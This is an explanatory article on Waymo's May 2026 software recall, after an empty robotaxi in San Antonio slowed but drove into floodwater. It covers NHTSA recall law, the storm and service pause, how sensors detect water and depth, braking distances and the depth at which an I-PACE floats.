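# Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded higher-speed roads

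## How Waymo's cars and American vehicle recalls work

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo then recalled the automated driving system in all 3,791 of its cars that could run without a driver. The case matters because the car failed after detecting the hazard, and because Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood while it worked on a lasting fix.

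### The service and its cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in driverless taxis. Its February blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Service reached 14 cities in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and the driverless fleet had grown to 4,488 by the end of November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

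Waymo's cars also often drive without passengers, so an empty one on a wet road is not unusual. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which uses data collected by a California state regulator, reports that Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September and that its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

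Waymo calls its automated driving system (ADS) the Waymo Driver. An ADS consists of the sensors, computers, software and maps that drive a vehicle with no human driver. Two generations of the Waymo Driver were in service at the time of the recall. The fifth is installed in the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV. The sixth goes first into the Ojai, an electric minivan built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and then into the Hyundai Ioniq 5, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo’s Wild-Looking Chinese Van Is Ready For Prime Time*. Waymo announced the start of driverless operations with the sixth generation in February 2026, and by August any rider in San Francisco, Phoenix or Los Angeles could get an Ojai, as Washenko reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026).

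Waymo's sixth-generation system has fewer sensors than its fifth. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, four lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses), six radars and a set of microphones for the newer system, with a view of up to 500 meters around the car. The fifth generation has 29 cameras and five lidars, and Electrek put the overall cut in sensors at 42%. Waymo (2026) said the sixth generation was suited to harsher weather, including extreme winters. The flood recall covered both generations, so cars with quite different sensors shared the defect.

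### What the software does and what people do

Automated driving involves several jobs, which overlap in practice. The sensors and the software that interprets their data work out what is around the car. Prediction estimates what other things on the road will do next. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Maps supply what the car cannot see from where it is, such as the lane layout beyond the next bend, and can mark places where it should not go. A system can do one of these jobs well and another badly, and in San Antonio the car did detect the water.

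In a letter of 17 February to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, Waymo gave an example of the jobs working together (Senator Markey's office, 2026). A remote worker had suggested a route to a stopped car. The car had detected a bicyclist, predicted that they would soon enter that route, and waited. When the road cleared, it backed up to make space and rejoined the traffic.

The remote worker in that story is part of what Waymo calls remote assistance. When the ADS encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of human agents. An agent looks at the scene and replies with information, such as whether the cabin is clean, or a suggestion, such as a path around an obstacle. The ADS keeps driving while it waits, and it can use or reject the suggestion. Agents do not monitor particular cars for problems. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions before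 a human answers.

About 70 agents are on duty at a time, roughly half of them in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. That is one agent for every forty-odd cars in the February fleet, which is decent evidence that people are not routinely driving them. Waymo told the senator that its agents do not steer the cars, though it disclosed that a specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February, nobody had used this tool outside training.

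This seems to conflict with the account of Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, who rode in a Waymo that got stuck in floodwater in May 2026. She told her paper that an agent had to reverse the car out. From the back seat, it would be hard to tell whether the agent steered the car or suggested a way back that the ADS then drove. Only the second is consistent with Waymo's letter. Outsiders have little means of checking, because Waymo treats the frequency of requests and its internal procedures as trade secrets. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a report that accused the whole industry of a "stunning lack of transparency" on the subject.

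The dispute makes little difference for a car approaching a flood at speed, because an agent takes seconds to answer and a car at 40 mph travels nearly 18 meters each second. The ADS does the braking, and Waymo told the senator that it does not design remote assistance requests to help avoid collisions in real time.

### From defect to recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US agency that oversees vehicle defects and recalls. A recall is the legal process by which a manufacturer reports and remedies a safety defect, and the vehicles don't necessarily have to leave the road during it. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a guide for the general public, explains that a defect legally relates to safety when it involves an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash happens. Because the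 test is based on risk, a manufacturer may have to issue a recall before anyone has been hurt.

What counts as an unreasonable risk is a matter of judgment. NHTSA's investigators rank suspected defects by severity and frequency on a color-coded grid. In the agency's sample grid, a fault that gives poor warning and could cause severe or fatal injury is yellow at the lowest frequency and red at every higher one. "Warning" here means something that a typical driver or occupant would notice, a standard that fits an empty car poorly. The grid helps NHTSA decide what to investigate, and manufacturers do not have to use it.

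The manufacturer usually decides whether to recall a vehicle. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, section 30118 of title 49, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it relates to safety "shall notify" the Secretary of Transportation and the owners, purchasers and dealers. Waymo's Safety Board makes this decision for the company. The government can also act first. It makes an initial decision that a defect exists, hears the manufacturer's arguments, and then makes a final decision and orders a recall. It seldom orders one, because manufacturers under investigation usually file a recall before NHTSA reaches a formal finding.

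The maker must send NHTSA a defect report within five working days of determining that a defect is safety-related, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), or 49 CFR Part 573. This is usually called a Part 573 report. In NHTSA's guide, the five days run from when the maker "knew or should have known" of the defect, which is stricter because a company then gains nothing by delaying its decision. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall on Friday 24 April, so the fifth working day was Friday 1 May.

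The first version of the report must identify the maker and the equipment, describe the defect and explain the danger. If the maker does not yet have other required details, such as the number of vehicles, the share that have the defect, a chronology and the plan for a remedy, it may send them within five working days of confirming them. A company can therefore announce a recall before it knows how to fix the fault, as Waymo did.

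NHTSA's specialists check the report for completeness and reply with an acknowledgement letter, in which they request anything missing. The letter confirms receipt of the report but does not approve the remedy. In its letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dated 11 May, NHTSA asked for a description of the final remedy.

With an ordinary car the slow part comes next. The maker has 60 days from its report to write to the owners, and it must offer them the remedy free of charge. If the remedy is not ready by then, the maker writes once about the defect and again when the repair is available. Owners may ignore both letters, because the law does not oblige them to have the work done. This is why NHTSA wants progress reports, which count the vehicles repaired and those out of reach through theft, scrapping or export. The maker files eight of them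 quarterly and then three annually, about five years' worth. (The 2020 text of Part 573 asks for only six quarters; Congress raised the number in 2021.)

### What "voluntary" means

Most recalls are called "voluntary", including many that began with an NHTSA investigation, as Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled* points out. The word is misleading if it suggests a favor to the public. A maker has some freedom in judging whether a fault is a defect and whether the defect relates to safety, but once it decides that both are true, it must report the defect and provide a remedy.

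A company also cannot safely avoid the question, because NHTSA can investigate whether it reported on time. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* includes consent orders against Takata, for failing to report a defect within the required period, and against Hyundai and Kia, for late recalls.

An NHTSA brochure describes three kinds of recall: those that makers start voluntarily, those that the agency's investigations influence, and those that it orders through the courts. Orders are uncommon. In 2019 the agency oversaw 966 recalls and needed 88 formal investigations, and it credits its informal discussions with manufacturers for much of the difference. A "voluntary" recall is one in which the maker acted first, and the maker has the same duties in all three kinds.

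### A maker that owns all the cars

Waymo fits this scheme awkwardly because it neither builds nor sells the vehicles. Jaguar and Zeekr build them, and Waymo's product is the ADS. The law covers makers of both vehicles and equipment, and NHTSA has a separate form for each. Waymo reported the flood defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), where it entered its fifth- and sixth-generation ADS as original equipment, which roughly means equipment on a vehicle when the first buyer receives it. The "E" in the recall number stands for equipment. Waymo did not give a reason for using the equipment form, but the choice makes sense because the fault lay in the ADS, and Waymo alleged nothing wrong with Jaguar's brakes or steering.

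On the same form, Waymo stated that it owns all the affected vehicles and so had no owners, dealers or distributors to notify. The notice rules exist to make manufacturers track down people who bought their products, perhaps years ago and secondhand. (NHTSA's acknowledgement letter still reminded Waymo to submit a draft of its letter to owners, in what looks like standard wording.) Because Waymo owns all the vehicles, the progress reports are also less informative than usual. They measure how many owners have come in for the repair, and Waymo can change its whole fleet in a day, as it did with its interim remedy on 20 April. It is still unclear whether the change works.

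A company that owns and runs its cars might argue that Part 573 does not apply to them, because the rule covers vehicles and equipment "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer" and the cars never left its control. Waymo did not make this argument about the flood defect and filed a report under Part 573.

### Three kinds of remedy

Part 573 leaves the form of a recall remedy largely open. The remedy for a faulty airbag is a new airbag, but a company that runs robotaxis can change things other than parts.

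A software update changes how the ADS behaves. A successful one would make a car stop at deep water on any road in any city, but engineers need time to write and test it. A map update changes the car's information about a place. Waymo could mark a low stretch of road so that its cars route around it, without changing the driving software, but the update would do nothing on unmarked roads. An operating restriction changes where and when the cars drive, for example by ruling out trips in a certain district during heavy rain. Waymo calls the conditions it permits the "approved scope of operation". It can narrow that scope within hours, but doing so protects a car only if somebody foresees the flood.

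Waymo's interim remedy for the flood defect was to restrict its cars' operation, partly through weather-related controls and partly through map changes. It reported no change to how the software responds to water, although NHTSA's letter places the defect in the software. Press accounts have blurred the distinction between restrictions and software fixes. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* blamed later trouble with standing water on a failed "software patch", but Waymo had reported only restrictions and map changes to NHTSA. If a car drives into water after a software fix, the fix is faulty, whereas under a restriction the same event may only mean that rain came sooner than forecast.

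If NHTSA doubts that a maker has carried out a recall properly, it can open an investigation called a recall query. According to the agency's guide, a query examines whether the maker properly notified owners and provided an adequate remedy within a reasonable time. *Q & A about Q’s*, an analysis by the consulting firm Stout, also includes recalls that appear to cover too few vehicles. NHTSA aims to finish a query within eight months. Waymo has no outside owners to notify, so a query about the company is likely to focus on the remedy. NHTSA has already opened one over Waymo's earlier recall concerning school buses.

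## The San Antonio flood of 20 April 2026

Thunderstorms stalled for hours along the Interstate 35 corridor in central Texas on Monday 20 April. Much of San Antonio lies in "Flash Flood Alley", a region where thin soil over limestone absorbs little rain and creeks can rise very fast. In June 2025, floodwater swept vehicles off an access road beside Loop 410 and killed 13 people in one morning, according to San Antonio Report's *San Antonio flooding leaves 1 dead after storms bring inches of rain*.

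### The storm and the warnings

The *April 2026 Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report* (Morris, 2026), written for the National Weather Service, records 5 to 6 inches of rain in a narrow band from northeastern San Antonio eastward. The city's airport received 4.42 inches, making this its third-wettest April day on record, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The normal total for all of April is 2.42 inches.

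Forecasters had warned of flooding since the early afternoon. At 2:48 pm, the National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Statement* (2026) kept a warning in force until 5 pm for the northeast of Bexar County, which contains San Antonio. Two to three inches of rain had already fallen, and rescuers had responded to a swift-water emergency at 2:10 pm. Forecasters rated the damage threat "considerable", the middle of their three levels, and told people not to drive on flooded roads. Their list of places likely to flood included the airport, where Waymo had begun serving riders three weeks earlier.

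They extended the warning several times. One version, reproduced in QWeather's *Flash Flood Warning issued April 20 at 8:02PM CDT* (2026), ran until 9 pm. By then, another two to four inches of rain had fallen on the north and center of the county since mid-to-late afternoon.

A San Antonio Express-News report, republished by Government Technology as *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, placed the Waymo accident on the night of 20 April. Waymo has given only the date, so it is unclear which warning was in force when the car reached the water. If the newspaper is right about the time, public warnings had been out for five hours or more, and Waymo still had at least one empty car on the streets.

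### Into the water

In its two-sentence account to NHTSA, Waymo called the flooded stretch of the 40 mph road "untraversable" and wrote that the car detected the water and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo did not give the time of day, the depth of the water, or the car's speed before or after it slowed.

Waymo also did not name San Antonio in that account or mention that the flood carried the car off. Those facts come from its statements to journalists and from local reporting. There is still strong evidence that the two accounts describe the same incident. The date and the empty car match, and ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reported that sources had told ABC News the San Antonio storm prompted the recall.

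Waymo described the event differently to the Express-News and to NHTSA. Its emailed statement to the paper said that the car entered a flooded road and that the current pulled it into "an active waterway". A company spokesman also told the paper that the car "was caught in the rising waters", which sounds as if the water rose around it. Waymo's report to NHTSA said that the water was already there and that the car detected it and drove in. The NHTSA account deserves more weight because Waymo was legally required to provide it and did so after its Safety Board had reviewed the event.

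No official or news outlet has publicly identified the road. WMMO (2026) reported that Waymo would not say where the flood swept the car away. A city spokesman told the Express-News that Waymo retrieved the car along Salado Creek, near Pletz Park on the east side. That location only slightly narrows the search for the road, because floodwater moves a car downstream and this one could have entered the creek some distance away or by a tributary.

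The City of San Antonio's *Flood Awareness Week* lists the city's worst low-water crossings, the places where a road dips through a creek bed. Old Seguin at Salado Creek ranks first, with 46 rescues from 2015 through 2025. There is no evidence that the Waymo was at this crossing.

According to the same city page, 12 to 18 inches of moving water can carry away most vehicles, including SUVs, so the accident may not have required deep water. Waymo's San Antonio fleet consisted of Jaguar I-Paces with the fifth-generation ADS, so the accident is direct evidence about only the older of the two recalled systems. Waymo must have had another reason for including the sixth generation, such as shared software.

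### Search and recovery

Waymo was still trying to recover the car on Tuesday evening, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026). FOX 7 Austin dated the accident to Tuesday, but Waymo's report to NHTSA gives the date as Monday. Salado Creek had kept rising through the night. At the Loop 13 gauge, it reached flood stage at 4 am on Tuesday, crested at 19.27 feet at 6:15 am and fell below flood stage at 9:30 am, according to Morris.

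A man died in the same creek that morning, within hours of the Waymo's accident, though his death was unrelated to the car. Police went to J Street Park at about 6:44 am after reports of someone calling for help from the trees, and found him in the water, holding on to a limb. He fell silent while they waited for firefighters, who later recovered his body.

Waymo got its car back on Friday 24 April, after most of a day's work. San Antonio Park Police let the company onto the Greenway Trail, a public path along the creek. Waymo said it had worked "in coordination with local emergency teams" and thanked the city's first responders, but the San Antonio Fire Department told the Express-News that it had taken no part in the recovery. The newspaper had asked the police department for its records of the accident and was still waiting for them in late April.

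Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall that same Friday. The company had already restricted its whole fleet on the night of the flood, while the car was still missing, so it must have learned the essentials of what had happened remotely, either from data the car had sent before or during the accident or from whoever was watching its position.

Human drivers also got stuck in floodwater during the storm. The Fire Department handled 24 calls for high-water investigations or rescues between 11 am on Monday and Tuesday morning, according to San Antonio Report, mostly to help drivers whose vehicles had stalled in the water. (Another outlet, quoting the same spokesman, put the number at 26.) Firefighters carried out only one full rescue, using a ladder truck to take two people out of a vehicle near Pinn Road.

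This is a weak defense of the Waymo. The company had a few dozen cars in San Antonio, and the flood carried off one of them. Two dozen calls in a city of about 1.5 million people is a much lower ratio, even allowing for drivers who escaped without calling anyone. One accident isn't enough to calculate a rate, but it doesn't suggest that the cars handled the storm better than people did.

### Other Waymos in Texas floodwater

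The accident was Waymo's second in San Antonio that month. About two weeks earlier, high water had stranded another car near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive. According to Clayton's Texas Public Radio report, *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026), that car was also empty and nobody was hurt. The Express-News confirmed the location, but neither outlet gave an exact date.

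The chronology Waymo gave NHTSA begins on 20 April and omits the McCullough Avenue car. The omission may be innocent, since the recall concerns higher-speed roads and Waymo may have regarded the earlier event as a different problem. But one of its cars had already had trouble with floodwater in San Antonio two weeks before the big storm, and the precautions Waymo took in between did not prevent a worse accident.

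On Thursday 30 April, several Waymos in Austin drove into standing water on Riverside Drive and stopped there, and human drivers had to squeeze around them, according to Hoodline's *Robotaxis Stall in Austin Floodwaters as Cops, Feds and Lawmakers Pile On* (2026). Hoodline labels the article as AI-assisted, so it needs some caution, but the weather at least is consistent with its account, since Morris recorded flash flooding in the region from a cold front that day. It is unclear whether anyone was aboard the cars.

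Unlike the San Antonio car, the Austin cars caused harm by blocking a road that was at least partly passable, since other drivers were getting past. Stopping in shallow water can delay traffic and possibly an ambulance, but a robotaxi that drives on into deep water may be lost. Making the cars more likely to stop will tend to cause more blockages like those in Austin unless the cars can also judge depth.

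The flood came ten days after Waymo restricted its fleet, and ABC13 reported that the company filed the recall on 30 April. The restrictions applied to higher-speed roads at times and places of elevated flood risk. It is unclear whether Riverside Drive met both conditions that day, and therefore whether the restrictions failed there or did not cover the road.

### What local officials said

San Antonio's officials appear to have said very little in public about driverless cars at flooded crossings. The city spokesman explained how Waymo reached the creek, and the Fire Department said it was not involved. Neither said whether the cars should have been out in the storm or what emergency crews should do when they find an empty one in the water.

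Austin's officials were more vocal. First responders and city leaders there wanted clearer rules and faster coordination with the companies, Hoodline reported, and state lawmakers and federal investigators might add their own requirements. This pressure resulted from a series of incidents with driverless cars, most recently the one on the flooded street.

Much of the local flood advice is meant for human drivers. The city asks motorists to plan routes that avoid its ten most dangerous crossings in heavy rain, and the weather service's slogan is "Turn around, don't drown". Emergency alerts go to people's phones. After the deaths in 2025, Bexar County approved sirens for high-risk areas and began developing a better flood-monitoring system with the San Antonio River Authority. An empty car won't respond to a siren unless its operator has arranged for it to. The monitoring system could be more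 useful if the county shares live readings and Waymo builds them into its routing.

### Five months without riders

Waymo stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio on the day of the flood and gave no date for resuming. The service had opened in February, less than two months earlier, in an area of 60 square miles.

By Tuesday 28 April, the San Antonio stoppage was Waymo's longest known anywhere. The company had previously halted service for a few days at most, during floods in Phoenix, protests in Los Angeles and a power cut in San Francisco. In Phoenix, a storm the previous September had trapped Waymos with passengers aboard, and service resumed after three days. Waymo told the Express-News that it would "resume service soon" in San Antonio, where it kept some cars on the roads for testing, with trained specialists inside.

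On 10 May Clayton reported that riders could expect the service back that week. Three days later Pope and Salazar (2026) reported in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*, for the local television station KSAT, that the cars were driving autonomously again but would carry no passengers until further notice. Waymo kept serving riders in other cities under the same recall, so the longer stoppage in San Antonio was a local decision.

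On 22 May, two days after the Atlanta flood, San Antonio was one of five cities where Waymo was not operating, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo described its pause in the four Texas cities as a precaution against forecast storms, but riders in San Antonio had already been without the service for a month.

*Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (Karlis, 2026) reported on 17 September, 150 days after the flood, that Waymo was carrying customers in the city again, though the first rides may have been slightly earlier. The cars had already been driving themselves around the city without customers for a few weeks, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). They had also done so in mid-May, so Waymo had evidently stopped and restarted these runs in between. Riders now had to join a waiting list for a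 fleet of a few dozen cars.

Waymo said it had made significant changes to its software for the return. CultureMap San Antonio described alerts that react faster to heavy rain and improvements in how the cars detect floodwater and adjust their routes. Better detection alone would not have prevented the April accident, so the change in how the cars respond is more relevant, but Waymo has published no test results for it. CultureMap San Antonio also wrote that Waymo had pulled all 3,791 cars off the road nationwide in May, which looks like a confusion with the recall.

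On 14 October Waymo opened its San Antonio service to anyone with its app, including rides to the airport (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Jesus Saenz, the city's director of airports, called the airport rides "a significant milestone for Waymo, our city and travelers".

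## Why the car slowed for floodwater but did not stop

Waymo told NHTSA that on higher-speed roadways its cars "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". It left the form's field for the cause blank. Any explanation of this behaviour is therefore an inference from that one sentence, the short chronology of 20 April, and what engineers know about sensors, brakes and water.

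### The stated defect

According to the sentence describing the defect, the car detected the water. The ADS rated the lane only "potentially" untraversable, so it had not established that the lane was impassable. The word "may" means the cars might sometimes stop. Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roadways, so it was presumably satisfied with how its cars respond to floods on slower streets, or regarded that as a separate matter.

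In its acknowledgement letter, NHTSA described the defect more bluntly, as software that may let a car "slow and then drive into standing water". This description doesn't mention that the car detected the water, so someone who read only the letter could conclude that the car never recognized it.

Waymo also estimated that 100% of the recalled systems had the defect. A dirty lens or a failed lidar would affect only individual cars, so the fault more likely lies in software common to both generations, or in its settings.

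Slowing down is the correct response to shallow water. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Fuad, Qian and Zhu, 2026) cites findings that a film of water one millimeter deep can cut tire grip by up to 61% at highway speeds, and that tires can start to ride up on a film of 0.56 to 1.5 millimeters. A careful driver who sees a wet patch slows down and keeps driving, and the San Antonio car did much the same at a flood.

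### How a car detects water

*3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras*, a 2017 paper, reviews several ways a camera can detect water from the light it reflects. Reflected light is polarized, particularly at low angles, so a camera with a polarizing filter can detect it. With an ordinary camera, software can look for patches that match the sky, or for a change in a puddle's color as the car approaches. None of these cues is dependable on its own, because the same flooded road can look silver at noon, brown when the water is muddy, and black at night.

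Lidar can measure the distance to dry asphalt because the asphalt scatters enough of each laser pulse back to the sensor. Smooth water acts more like a mirror and reflects most of a low-angled pulse away from the car. *FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) reports that lidars often get no reliable return across most of a flooded stretch. The resulting gap in the data is a useful clue to a flood but not proof, since dark or distant surfaces also return little light.

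*WaterScenes* (2023), a paper on self-driving boats, reports that radar works in fog and darkness but produces few points and picks up clutter from reflections off the water. On a flooded road, radar may be more useful for tracking the vehicles ahead than for detecting the water.

Malone and colleagues, at the Queensland University of Technology, collected the first dataset they know of that records flooded roads with a self-driving car's full set of sensors. They drove a Renault Zoe as close as they safely could to water at five places around Brisbane, mostly after the floods of early 2025, and later recorded the same roads dry. The dataset has about 5,340 samples, each with camera images, lidar data and the car's position.

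They then tested existing camera-based models on the flooded roads. They scored each model by intersection over union, which is the area that both the model and the human labelers marked as water, divided by the area that either marked. A model they trained on one site scored 86.88% there, but only 6.93% to 31.06% at the other four. The best score by any model at a site it had not trained on was 43.42%. These are public research models with little training data, so the scores are better evidence of how hard the task is than of how well Waymo does it.

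Malone and colleagues found two errors relevant to the recall. The models tended to miss water at longer distances, where a car would need to start braking, even when they marked it fairly well close up. They also marked water on dry roads with shadows or uneven surfaces, which would cause sudden, unnecessary braking in a working robotaxi.

*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) describes the perception systems of today's self-driving cars as "largely blind to standing water" and unable to estimate its depth. "Largely blind" is too strong for Waymo, whose car did detect the flood, but the claim about depth may well be right.

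### Why depth is harder to judge than presence

A car's sensors detect the surface of floodwater but usually not the road beneath it, so they usually cannot measure how deep the water is. Floodwater is often muddy, and even clear water is hard to see into from a low angle. People have the same problem, and the National Weather Service tells drivers that it is impossible to know how deep floodwater is just by looking at it.

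Researchers get around this by estimating depth from something of known size standing in the water. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (2026) describes earlier methods that locate pedestrians and vehicles in an image, or compare the waterline with a person's joints. If the water reaches a man's knees, it is about half a meter deep. Such methods had an average error of about 12 cm, according to Fuad and colleagues, and they fail when no suitable person or object is in view.

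Fuad and colleagues adapted an open vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to estimate water depth in centimeters. They trained it on about 610,000 synthetic street scenes from a video-game engine, with water up to 40 cm deep and varied weather and light. Its average error was 0.40 cm on 16,000 further synthetic scenes with several vehicles each. At an earlier stage of training, its average error on single-vehicle scenes was 5.65 cm. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the extra vehicles, which let the model compare several waterlines, but they introduced finer depth steps at the same time and did not test the two changes separately. On 300 real images, a slimmer version of the model was 98.62% accurate, compared with 86.61% for an older method.

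The errors are much larger in *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation* (Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor, 2025), which used 654 photographs of real floods in New York, submitted by residents. Its method reduced the average error from 15.62 cm to 8.75 cm and was more accurate than the unaided model on 69.3% of the images. Some of the remaining error may come from inaccurate reports, since the estimates were checked against depths that residents had reported.

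These results come from different models and images, so they are not directly comparable, but the New York figure is probably the better guide for a robotaxi. A car that comes to a flood at night, with no other vehicle in the water, has little to judge the depth against. Most of this work uses single still images, whereas a moving car gets continuous views from several sensors, which should help. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* reports that its model needs more computing hardware than a typical car has.

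A robotaxi might estimate depth better by using its map. If the map includes the height of the road surface, the ADS could find where the edge of the water meets the road, assume that the water is level, and subtract the road's height from the water's. If the water's edge is 40 cm higher than the bottom of a dip, the water is 40 cm deep at the bottom. Malone and colleagues recorded dry roads partly so that others could develop map-based methods. It is unclear whether Waymo uses one. The calculation is also less reliable where a fast current keeps the water from being level or the flood has washed away the road. The car must also know exactly where it is, which flooding can make harder. Eight systems that recognize a place from a photograph made no errors on the dry Brisbane roads, but their success rates fell by 5 to 18 percentage points on average when the roads were flooded.

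### Stopping from 40 mph

The car may have detected the water too late to stop. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 40 mph (58.7 feet per second), that distance depends on how hard the car brakes and how well the tires grip.

For gentle braking, American highway designers assume a deceleration of 11.2 feet per second squared, which is comfortable for most drivers and manageable on wet roads. According to the design standard, as reproduced by Engineers Edge, most drivers exceed 14.8 feet per second squared when stopping for something unexpected. For hard braking, Consumer Reports measured an average stopping distance of 132 feet from 60 mph on a dry track. At the same deceleration, stopping from 40 mph would take about 59 feet. The I-PACE can also slow with its electric motors alone, at up to 0.4 times the acceleration of gravity, according to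 Jaguar Land Rover's *Jaguar I-PACE Electric Performance*.

| Braking from 40 mph | Deceleration | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle, as highway designers assume | 0.35 g | 154 ft (47 m) |
| I-PACE motors alone, at their maximum | 0.40 g | 134 ft (41 m) |
| Typical driver, unexpected obstacle | 0.46 g | 116 ft (35 m) |
| Hard, dry test track | 0.91 g | 59 ft (18 m) |
| Hard, with 61% less grip | 0.36 g | 150 ft (46 m) |

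The last row uses the largest loss of grip that Fuad and colleagues cite. Their figure is for highway speeds, so it overstates the loss at 40 mph, but it shows that rain can make an emergency stop as long as a gentle one on a good surface.

These distances don't include reaction time. TxDOT, the Texas transportation department, allows a human driver 2.5 seconds to react, which adds 147 feet at 40 mph and brings the total to about 300 feet. An ADS should react much faster, but each half-second adds 29 feet. A Waymo at that speed would therefore have to recognize the flood from perhaps 180 feet away to stop gently.

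That distance is well within the range of the car's sensors, but water is harder to recognize from there than a truck. Waymo has not said how far away the car was when it detected the flood, so it may have detected it too late to stop. But that explanation fits the filing poorly. Waymo wrote that the car "proceeded at reduced speed", which suggests that it carried on rather than ran out of room while braking. Slowing down also shortens the distance needed to stop, and a gentle stop from 20 mph takes only 38 feet. Unless the car had barely slowed by the time it reached the water, it probably had a second chance to stop.

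### The depth at which an I-PACE floats

A car floats when the water it displaces weighs as much as the car. Jaguar Land Rover lists the I-PACE's unladen mass as 2,133 kg and its length as 4.682 meters. The mass includes fluids but no driver, so it is appropriate for an empty robotaxi. CarExpert lists a body width of 1.895 meters and a ground clearance of 185 millimeters.

If the body were a sealed box with a flat floor, its footprint would be 4.682 × 1.895 meters, or 8.87 square meters. Each centimeter of water above the floor would then support about 89 kg, and 24 cm would support the whole car. With the 18.5 cm under the floor added, the car would float in water 42.5 cm deep, or about 17 inches.

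A real I-PACE would probably need slightly deeper water to float than the sealed box, because its corners are rounded, its wheel arches are open, and water leaks in. If the submerged part filled only 80% of the box, the car would float at about 19 inches. Waymo's sensors and computers also add weight, but even at 2,670 kg, the maximum loaded weight in Jaguar's brochure, the sealed box would float at 19 inches.

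Jaguar's wading depth, the deepest water the car is supposed to be able to drive through, is 500 millimeters according to CarAdvice's *2019 Jaguar I-Pace SE long-term review*, or nearly 20 inches. The sealed box would already be afloat at that depth, which is another reason to prefer the upper end of the estimate. (Fuad and colleagues cite a risk of battery fires in electric cars in water deeper than about 15 to 25 cm, which is hard to reconcile with Jaguar's figure.)

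A current can carry off a car well before the water is deep enough to float it. At 12 inches, water would support about half the weight of the box-shaped I-PACE, leaving the tires with roughly half their normal grip while the current pushes against the side. According to the National Weather Service's *Flood Safety for You and Your Family*, moving water can carry off a small car at 12 inches and larger vehicles, including SUVs, at 18 to 24 inches. The I-PACE's estimated floating depth of 17 to 19 inches is close to the bottom of the SUV range, but it applies to still water, so a strong current could move the car at a lower depth than the SUV guidance suggests.

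The National Weather Service's *Turn Around, Don't Drown* also warns that a vehicle can lose contact with the road in only six inches of water. Six inches would not reach the floor of a stationary I-PACE, so it would not float the car. The warning makes more sense for a lower car, or for one moving fast enough that its tires ride up on the water.

Only about five inches (12 cm) of depth separate water that supports half the car's weight from water that lifts it completely. An average error of 8.75 cm, as in the New York photographs, is most of that gap. An estimate with that error can distinguish a puddle from a deep flood, but it isn't accurate enough to decide whether a foot of water is safe. The ADS would also need to estimate the speed of the current.

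### Possible causes

Uncertainty about depth fits Waymo's wording well. An ADS that can detect water but not measure its depth would rate a lane "potentially" untraversable, and slowing down gives it time to collect more data. But depth is just as hard to see on a 25 mph street, and Waymo limited the defect to faster roads, so something that depends on speed must also be involved. It could be distance, since a faster car has to start braking while the water is still far away and hard to make out. Distance is a less convincing explanation when the car has already slowed down and still drives in.

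A penalty on stopping in a fast lane would explain the role of speed better. Planning software commonly compares actions by assigning each one penalties for collision risk, delay, discomfort and so on. Engineers have good reason to set a high penalty for stopping in a 40 mph lane, where a driver behind may not react in time. If that penalty is too high compared with the one for entering a flood, slowing down and continuing will have the lowest total penalty.

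Waymo has admitted to wrong priorities in two other recalls. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on school buses, it wrote that its remedy stops the automated driving system from prioritizing movement to avoid impeding other vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, on freeways, it wrote that its remedy "more appropriately" prioritizes construction zones over other hazards. These admissions are only circumstantial evidence about the floodwater problem, since neither defect involved water.

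Engineers might also have set a high threshold for stopping so that the car would not stop for ordinary puddles. A robotaxi in a rainy city encounters puddles all day and has to drive through nearly all of them. The threshold for stopping would have to be separate from the one for detection, and higher, because Waymo wrote that the car in San Antonio detected "potentially untraversable flood water". It would also have to be higher on fast roads than on slow ones.

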